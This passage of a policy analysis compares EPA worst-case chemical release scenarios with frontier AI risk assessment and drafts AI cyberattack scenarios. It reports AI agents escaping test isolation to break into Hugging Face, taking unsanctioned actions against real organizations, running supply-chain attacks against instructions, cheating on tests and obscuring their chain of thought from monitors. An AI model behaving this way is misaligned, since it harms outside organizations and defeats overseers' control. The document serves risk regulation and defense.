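| Illinois SB 315 | "more than 50 people" | "more than $1,000,000,000" | January 1, 2027; some duties, including audits, from January 1, 2028 |
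| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | AI Act duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

An operator under the EPA rule starts with a release and counts the people within its reach, however many there are. The state laws instead specify a number of victims and leave developers to work out which events could produce that many.

The threshold is not very high by the standards of chemical accidents. The Graniteville chlorine release killed nine people and put 75 in hospital, so it would pass the threshold if a hospital admission counts as a serious injury, which is unclear from the acts' definitions. An earlier draft, apparently of the California bill, set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

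The words "single incident" have much the same effect as the EPA's limit to a single vessel. If a model helped with 40 unrelated attacks that each seriously injured five people, the total would be 200 serious injuries, but no single attack would meet the threshold. The laws also exclude risk from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore has to compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. A chemical plant doesn't need this comparison, because it can check whether the chlorine is in its tank.

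### Scenarios in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's relevant chapter and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

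A company that signs the Code works through five steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.
2. It writes scenarios in which each risk might come about.
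3. It models the risk by tracing the pathways that lead from the model to the harm.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it is.

The EPA's air rule has no counterpart to the last two steps. But the Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both choices are "appropriate". The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate". One company could write a single short scenario for cyberattacks while a competitor wrote 20 long ones, and each could argue that its choice was appropriate.

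The choice of scenario also affects how thoroughly the company has to test its model. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation, since a model may do badly on a test only because it lacks the right tools or instructions. The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the attackers in the relevant scenario, so the minimum is lower for an amateur than for a team of specialists. A separate requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits the advantage of choosing an amateur, but doesn't determine which attacker to assume.

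The Code is much more specific about theft of the model. Companies must design their security to withstand, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The group already has major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the company. This is the Code's closest equivalent to the EPA's prescribed wind speed, because every company has to plan for at least the same outside attacker. The Code applies this attacker to security but not to misuse scenarios.

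### The closest thing to a required pair

The company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Safeguards are measures that limit harm from an AI model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or isolating it from networks. Like the EPA's two scenarios, the comparison gives one result that shows the hazard and another that accounts for protection.

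The resemblance is incomplete because "fully elicited" describes how thoroughly testers draw out the model's abilities and doesn't expressly require them to switch off every safeguard. However, the Code separately gives testing teams access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company also doesn't have to use the same attacker or the same event in both halves of the comparison, although it would make little sense to use different ones.

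The Code also doesn't distinguish between passive and active mitigation. A company may count any safeguard, but its safety margin must allow for someone getting around the safeguard or turning it off. The company has to test its safeguards under attack, for instance by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model answers what it would normally refuse). The EPA worst case doesn't need such a test for a scrubber, because the operator can't count the scrubber.

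### When a scenario exempts a model

A company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary for a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The company must not foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

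This is a little like Program 1. However, the EPA refused to base Program levels on a scenario the operator chooses, while the Code lets a company's own view of which scenarios are foreseeable count toward an exemption. The benchmark condition probably does more to prevent abuse, because a more capable model will usually fail it whatever scenarios the company writes.

The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months, whereas a chemical plant normally has five years to make its update.

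### What the three states ask for

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

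The law names some kinds of event but doesn't define scenarios for them. Besides the three in the definition of catastrophic risk, the framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. These events resemble the burst hoses and leaking valves that the EPA lists for the alternative release. The developer must consider them, but the law doesn't specify what severity or attacker to assume, or whether to assume that the safeguards work.

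It doesn't ask for a numerical probability either. Its only reference to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", and a developer could leave out a severe but remote event by arguing that nobody could reasonably foresee it. The EPA's worst case ignores likelihood, so a company can't leave out a release on that ground.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm summary. The Assembly text of that amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, largely follows California's law. It requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", and it excludes a fall in share value from the billion dollars of property loss. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and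 consider further reporting requirements.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

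The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. An audit could therefore catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but not necessarily one that had promised only an easy test. Similarly, an EPA inspection would not necessarily catch an operator that assumed a small leak and documented its reasons.

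New York's penalties may discourage developers from making ambitious commitments. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. A developer that commits to analyzing ten severe scenarios has more ways to break its framework than one that promises an "appropriate" analysis.

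| Question | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer write a scenario? | Yes, for each systemic risk | No; it must assess catastrophic risk |
| Who chooses it? | The developer, though four risks are compulsory | The developer, if it uses scenarios; the law names some kinds of event |
| Are any assumptions fixed? | A minimum outside attacker for security, but none for misuse | None on the attacker, the event or the testing conditions |
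| Do safeguards count? | Yes, with a safety margin and a comparison with the fully elicited model | Yes; no separate result without them |
| Is a likelihood required? | Yes, in words or numbers | Only through "foreseeable and material" |
| Who sees the result? | The AI Office gets the report; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary, with redactions; the state also gets confidential summaries about internal use |

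The confidential summaries, which developers normally send to the state every three months, are exempt from public-records laws. Residents therefore learn least about the risks of using a model inside the company, which may happen before the model is released.

### How developers assess capability without safeguards

The state laws partly copy what developers were already doing. California's legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds and specify the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

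The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. It then judges separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

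Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum capability each one requires. It calls these minimums "critical capability levels", the levels at which a model might pose a heightened risk if nobody took measures against it. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, testers were to assume that outsiders might jailbreak or steal the model, and so to test it without safety training that could conceal its abilities.

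All three approaches separate the hazard from the protection, as the EPA does. But the EPA's calculation produces a distance and a number of residents, while a capability test shows only whether the model has crossed a threshold. A developer may use a threat scenario to set that threshold, but a model just over it and one far beyond it can receive the same label.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) came closer to a worst-case analysis. It studied gpt-oss, which OpenAI was preparing to release with open weights, so that anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of a well-equipped attacker and trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other models.

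The altered model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

The researchers ignored safeguards that a user could remove, much as a plant operator ignores shutoff valves when estimating a worst-case release. Their estimate of the maximum is less certain than the operator's, however, because a tank's capacity is fixed, while someone may find a better way to train or equip a model after its release. Their result was also relative to other models, so it includes no estimate of how many people an attack might harm.

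### Why two developers' conclusions are hard to compare

Suppose two companies have equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and both assess the risk that someone uses their model for a cyberattack. The state laws don't rule out either company's approach.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One amateur with a month to spare | A funded team of specialists |
| Access | The public service, with safeguards on | A stolen copy, with safeguards removed |
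| Harm it counts as severe | Thousands of casualties | More than 50 casualties |
| Published conclusion | Low risk | High risk before safeguards, moderate after |

The difference comes entirely from the assumptions, but a reader would probably think that Company A had the safer model. The chlorine example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since changing only the weather shortens the rural distance from 3.0 miles to 0.6. But the plant's filing has a box for the weather, so a reader can see what the plant assumed. The state laws give developers no standard list of assumptions to fill in when they publish a summary.

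The third row is plausible. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The state thresholds are far lower. An incident with 200 deaths could count as catastrophic in California and still fall short of OpenAI's definition, so a statement that a model stays below OpenAI's threshold doesn't establish that it stays below California's.

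### Should the law leave scenarios to developers?

A legislature has good reasons not to prescribe a formula for estimating harm from AI. The EPA could prescribe a wind speed because engineers had models that calculated a distance from a release rate and a wind speed. Nobody has an equally well-tested way to estimate casualties from an AI model's test scores, so a fixed formula could make a guess look like a measurement.

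Lawmakers would also struggle to keep up with the technology. The EU chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but even that may be too slow when a model can gain new abilities from a change of tools. A developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does. Companies required to analyze the same few attacks might concentrate on those and overlook a danger not on the list, as the scenarios filed for the facility in West, Texas, left out ammonium nitrate. A detailed official scenario for a biological attack could also help an attacker.

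The California legislature's findings in SB 53 support prescribing scenarios. The legislature found that developers' reporting is not consistently good enough and called for it to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The act makes reporting mandatory, but it standardizes only the topics developers cover, not the assumptions behind their answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to write mild scenarios. Under the EU Code, an unacceptable risk should stop a release, so they have more to gain from mild scenarios than a water plant has from picking a small leak.

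The objections to fixed scenarios are much weaker against a law that sets the conditions of the assessment than against one that dictates the attack. The conditions could include testing the model with its safeguards off, assuming an attacker with a stated budget and counting harm from the same threshold. Developers could still choose the attack, and a regulator could update the conditions without publishing anything dangerous. New York's new office could perhaps ask for such conditions under its power to add reporting requirements. The EU's AI Office could encourage them through guidance, since companies that sign the Code agree to read it together with the Office's guidance on the AI Act.

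## Drafting a worst-case and an alternative scenario for a frontier AI model

No law or published proposal seems to contain a pair of AI scenarios like the EPA's. But researchers have proposed ways to choose and quantify scenarios, and government testers have measured some of the quantities a worst-case scenario would need. For a cyberattack, those measurements are enough to draft the first half of the calculation, the part that corresponds to a chemical's release rate. The second half would estimate how many people the attack would harm, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

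### Published proposals for AI risk scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closest to providing a standard set of scenarios. In it, Barrett and colleagues modeled nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each, they estimated how much AI adds to the expected damage and how much of the increase comes from more attacks, more successful attacks or different targets. They offer the results as first estimates for others to criticize, and don't present the scenarios as ones every developer should use.

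Barrett and colleagues used a six-step method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025). The first step narrows a vast number of possible scenarios to a few. Murray and colleagues favor scenarios that were common in past incidents and those in which an AI model's abilities would matter most, and they add some that were previously impossible. They leave out implausible ones, such as an unskilled attacker taking on a well-guarded defense target, and check their choices with cyber experts.

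The later steps estimate how often an attack starts, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 150 a year and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $4.5 million, so AI adds $2.5 million a year. Like a Dutch risk assessment, this method needs probabilities, but Murray and colleagues have no standard failure frequencies and rely heavily on expert judgment about what a model's test scores imply.

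*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a second one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each depends on the causes that lead to it. The second method describes a single attack in less detail, but it can include the defenders' protections and is meant to show when a risk crosses a threshold for action, such as pausing a release. The comparison, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on which kind of model suits which risk. If two groups model the same scenario in different ways, their results are hard to compare.

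Touzet and colleagues write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that most other structured work on AI scenarios has gone into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier model's safety case should cover, or who should decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds instead of concrete accidents, which makes the safeguards harder to justify. A prescribed pair of scenarios would settle which events to cover and who decides, though only by convention, as the EPA did when it chose a 10-minute gas release and a liquid pool one centimeter deep.

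### An AI counterpart for each part of the EPA rule

The table below and the two scenarios that follow are an original draft with no official standing, and their figures are illustrative.

| EPA element | Draft counterpart for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest vessel | The most capable model the developer holds, released or not | Its abilities depend on its tools, time and computing power |
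| Administrative control | No credit for a written limit on how many copies may run | None in the worst case, since a thief would ignore the limit |
| 10-minute release | 100 agents working for seven days, with up to $200,000 of computing | The figures are arbitrary |
| Ignored cause | Every safeguard fails, for whatever reason | The developer learns nothing about how to prevent the failure |
| Assumed actor | A person with a full copy of the model who sets a goal and gives no more help | A skilled team could achieve more |
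| Passive mitigation | Isolation that the same model has tried and failed to escape | A later model may succeed |
| Active mitigation | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and human response, in the alternative scenario only | Few published tests measure their effect |
| Weather | A standard test network with fixed defenses | Real defenses vary widely |
| Endpoint | Administrator-level control of another organization's system without its consent | The harm depends on the organization |
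| Receptors | Types of organization exposed, and the people who rely on them | No distance limits who is exposed |
| Accident history | Every known case of a model acting outside its authorized scope, including near misses | Developers may not notice or report them |

Here, an agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. The first row includes unreleased models because of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of that attack to an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a scenario covering only released models would have left it out.

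OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself as two routes to severe cyber harm. The draft worst case assumes a malicious user, but the calculation would be the same for a model that pursued the goal on its own. The draft also assumes that the user gives no further help, because the available tests measure what models do alone. This makes the scenario milder than it could be.

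The endpoint is a model gaining control of a system, which testers can observe. It could also have been the casualty threshold in the state AI laws, but there is no accepted way to calculate a number of casualties from a model's abilities. Control of a system is a less consistent measure of harm than the EPA's endpoint. Chlorine at 3 parts per million is about as dangerous on one street as on the next, but a model that controls a hospital's network can do much more harm than one that controls a bakery's.

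### Calculating the worst case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a test that closely matches this endpoint. Its simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. A model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the median time and cost for two OpenAI models, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of successful runs.

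Suppose a developer's best model performs as GPT-6.2 Astra did. The calculation divides the total working time by the time each network takes:

networks = agents × hours ÷ hours per network

1. The 100 agents work for seven days, or 168 hours, which makes 16,800 hours in total.
2. The median run took 15.4 hours. Dividing 16,800 by 15.4 gives about 1,090 networks.
3. The median run cost $168, so 1,090 of them cost about $183,000, which is within the limit of $200,000.

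| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Networks in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | About 1,090 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | About 390 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0 |

The result corresponds to a release rate in pounds per minute, not to a distance or a population. It doesn't mean that the model could take over 1,090 real organizations in a week, because Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, human users or security team. Its software patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

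Most of these conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company, but the comparison with an average company is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

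According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards its results as a minimum for the model's abilities and thinks that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve them. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But 12 successes in 12 runs don't establish that the model always succeeds, because a model that solved 78 percent of runs would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of solving 12 in a row.

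The choice of 100 agents also matters more than most of the EPA's assumptions. Ten times as many agents would give ten times as many networks, while ten times as much chlorine makes the distance only about three times as long. The number of networks is therefore useful mainly for comparing models under the same conditions. The newer Astra would get through nearly three times as many networks as its predecessor, a difference that a capability threshold could hide.

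The test network in an AI scenario corresponds to the weather in an EPA scenario. The EPA can use the same wind speed for decades, but a test network stops being useful once every new model solves it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. A regulator would need a series of increasingly difficult networks, kept secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.

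### When isolation deserves credit

The EPA lets a plant count a dike in its worst-case scenario if the dike would survive the event that breaks the tank. The obvious counterpart for AI is isolation, which keeps a model away from the internet and other outside systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI relied on isolation while testing its models' hacking abilities with other safeguards switched off.

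OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how that isolation failed. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. From July 8, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their test questions. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers. The incident therefore reached the draft scenario's endpoint.

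The EPA's condition is harder to meet here because the event that releases the hazard is itself an attack on the barrier. A dike usually has to withstand a flood of liquid, but this isolation had to withstand agents that were searching for a gap in it. It also depended on software that had to keep running, so it was not strictly passive in the EPA's sense. A computer with no physical connection to any network is closer to a dike, provided that nobody carries the model out on a storage device.

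A scenario that takes credit for isolation could quickly become wrong. Agents had reached the internet through the same service by May 26. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service, and the company shut it down. It blocked the known routes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. Agents began exploiting another unknown flaw the next day.

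The draft worst case would therefore give credit for isolation only under three conditions:

- The model has no route to outside systems, including through shared internal services.
- Independent testers have given the same model, with its other safeguards off, a serious chance to escape, and it has failed.
- The testers repeat the exercise after any significant change to the model or its surroundings.

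OpenAI's environment would have failed the first condition. The company now argues that each security goal needs several independent controls, because nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It says high-risk code will run behind two separate layers of network isolation. This is sensible, but two layers can fail together if they share an unnoticed connection, so the developer would still have to test them.

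In a separate incident at AISI in July, several agents misused the internet access that AISI had given them, but none tried to break into its other systems. The incident therefore didn't test whether their sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which they ran) could stop such an attempt, just as a year without a spill doesn't test a dike. It isn't enough evidence to give the sandbox credit as a barrier.

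Isolation gets no credit for a model that customers use over the internet, just as a building gets none for chemicals that workers handle outdoors. It also can't contain a copy that has already left the company. OpenAI has added encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model), along with stricter isolation and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption should make theft harder, but the worst case assumes that someone has a working copy.

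A safeguard inside the model could in principle survive copying. On October 26, 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but further training could undo it in some cases. As with isolation, the safeguard should count only if testers have tried to remove it and failed.

### What the 2026 test rates measure

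A developer might also want to use a rate from the AISI incident in an alternative scenario. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cyber task by seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, or about 8 percent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations.

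The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8 percent |

Even 21 percent isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

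In September, AISI published results from a simulation in which no live systems were at risk. In 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means it got malicious code into software that others use. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only local parts of the environment were in scope. The classifiers were off here too, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

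Reported rates vary even for a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 3 percent of runs in the July incident and completed supply-chain attacks in 6.3 percent of the simulated runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that it tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs in another set of AISI cyber tests. AISI counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action toward the task's goal as cheating. Anyone who quotes a rate in a scenario therefore has to state what the testers counted and how they set up the test.

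We can't use attack rates measured without classifiers as estimates of the rates with them. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden attack in 30 percent of runs. A classifier that stopped 99 percent of those attempts would leave a rate of 0.3 percent, while one that stopped half would leave 15 percent. These figures also assume that a blocked model stops trying. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a test, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment, so a persistent model might try again in a way the classifier misses.

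Neither AISI nor OpenAI seems to have published an equivalent rate for GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers on. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face incident. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

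These findings suggest that the safeguards on public products reduce the risk considerably, but the findings don't establish the missing rate. The hundredfold reduction came from instructions and software, not classifiers. OpenAI measured it on a different test, so dividing AISI's 29.2 percent by 100 wouldn't give a valid rate. OpenAI also says that a reduction of this size can occur, not that it is the average.

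OpenAI and AISI seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card says Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope, whereas AISI found that it made more unsanctioned attacks. Both can be right, because their tests differed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* refers to tests in realistic browsing and office settings, where the model may behave well, while AISI based its simulation partly on earlier incidents. A developer that could choose which of these results to file would have much the same freedom as a chemical plant choosing its dispersion model.

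### Choosing the alternative scenario

In the draft alternative scenario, a developer tests a model's hacking abilities with internet access on and classifiers off. One agent attacks an outside organization to complete its task and gains administrator-level control of a system there. AISI's rates at least come from this kind of setting, but they don't measure the probability of reaching the endpoint.

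This event is easy to defend as more likely than the worst case because it doesn't require anyone to steal the model, and similar events have occurred. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during Anthropic's tests, and an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system. The incident at AISI probably fell short of the endpoint, since a software maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. AISI acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

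The alternative scenario can count monitoring and human response, so the main question is how quickly someone stops the agent. That time should be measured from the agent's first unauthorized action rather than from the alert, just as a chemical release starts when the hose breaks. AISI ended all the runs within one hour of its alert, but the agents had been acting outside their scope since July 25, three days before the alert. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access on July 8 and the alert on July 19 that led the company to them.

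OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. The effect of these different response times is large:

| Basis for the response time | Time available to one agent | Networks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new targets, if monitors notice at once | 1 hour | 0 |
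| Incident at AISI | About 3 days | About 5 |
| Hugging Face incident | 11 days | About 17 |

A developer that assumed a one-hour response could argue that no agent would reach the endpoint, because even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. It would then have no harmful alternative release to report, just as the wastewater plant has none because its scrubber keeps the chlorine on site. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but monitoring could also fail, as the shutoff valves at Festus did when they should have stopped the chlorine.

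The draft therefore uses three days, the figure from the incident at AISI. A developer could use a shorter time after showing in unannounced drills that it can respond within that time. The developer would have to repeat the drills for each new model, because monitoring may become less reliable. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read.

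### Both scenarios on one form

| Field | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The most capable one held, performing like GPT-6.2 Astra | The same |
| Event | Not specified | One agent in a cyber test attacks an outside organization |
| Assumed actor | A person with a full copy who sets the goal and gives no more help | The model, acting outside its instructions |
| Number of agents | 100 | 1 |
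| Duration | 7 days | 3 days |
| Computing cost | About $183,000 | About $790 |
| Isolation | No credit | No credit, because the test allows internet access |
| Classifiers | Off | Off, as in the AISI tests |
| Monitoring and human response | No credit | Staff stop the agent after 3 days |
| Target's defenses | Automated protection, with nobody watching | Automated protection and a security team |
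| Endpoint | Administrator-level control without consent | The same |
| Result | About 1,090 test networks | One outside organization, by assumption |
| Chance of success against these defenses | 12 of 12 test runs | Blank |
| Types of organization exposed | Hospitals, utilities, public services, banks, software suppliers | Software suppliers |
| Number of people affected | Blank | Blank |

The alternative scenario has no success rate because Zero Energy had no security team, and Haigh said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. AISI could measure this rate by running the same network with human defenders.

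The number of people affected is harder to estimate. A network attack can reach any connected organization, not just those inside a circle on a map, and the effects depend on what each organization does. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Millions of people still couldn't use many of its online benefit services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. One compromised organization can affect more people than a hundred others, so multiplying 1,090 networks by an average number of customers would produce a meaningless total.

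A developer could only guess at three more quantities: the rate at which attacks get past the classifiers on a public product, the extra harm a skilled human team could do with the model, and the upper limit of the model's abilities. If the form had fields for these, they would have to stay blank. The EPA left the likelihood of a release off its form for much the same reason.

The accident history would go on a separate page, and it should include warning signs as well as completed attacks. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside reviews may not cover them either. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents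 hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the agents' internet access in May and the alert in June.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A model's abilities have no fixed limit like the quantity a tank can hold. A 2026 AISI post explains that giving agents a larger computing budget changes which tasks they can solve. A developer can therefore make a model look weaker by testing it with a small budget. The best solution is for the regulator to prescribe the budget, as the EPA prescribes a 10-minute release. This doesn't reveal the model's maximum, but it prevents a developer from improving its result by choosing a smaller budget. The regulator would have to raise the budget as computing gets cheaper, or the test would gradually stop representing the worst case.

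A more serious problem is the lack of a tested method for estimating harm from capability. Even dispersion models, which did well in the Utah field trials, implied far more casualties at Graniteville than occurred. Jackson and colleagues describe benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not of how likely or damaging its use would be. They also note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent without good reason, although a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

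A developer can still stop the calculation at the last step supported by evidence and file the number of test networks. This number allows comparisons between models, although critics could fairly object that it means little to a hospital manager. It also requires no baseline of attacks without AI, because the draft worst case measures what the model can do in total. Estimates of how much harm AI adds do need that baseline, which Jackson and colleagues expect to become harder to find as attackers adopt the technology.

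A chemical tank can empty only once, and the gas then disperses, but someone with a stolen model can copy it and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. Seven days therefore doesn't limit the possible harm as the amount of gas in a tank does. It can serve only as a unit for comparison, and the form should include that caveat. When a developer releases a model openly, part of the worst case has already happened, because anyone can already get a copy. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so the worst case for a closed model may give some warning of what anyone will be able to run within a year.

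Because attackers adapt, it is hard to count on any safeguard to keep working. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for creating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. Attackers, unlike a gas cloud, also choose their targets, so the average level of defense is a poor guide to how well defended those targets will be. Both problems support using a worst case without probabilities. Nobody has a reliable failure rate for safeguards against attackers who learn, and the EPA's method can cover a sabotaged tank without one. The difficulty remains in the alternative scenario, where a developer may count a classifier that worked last month even though attackers may since have found a way around it.

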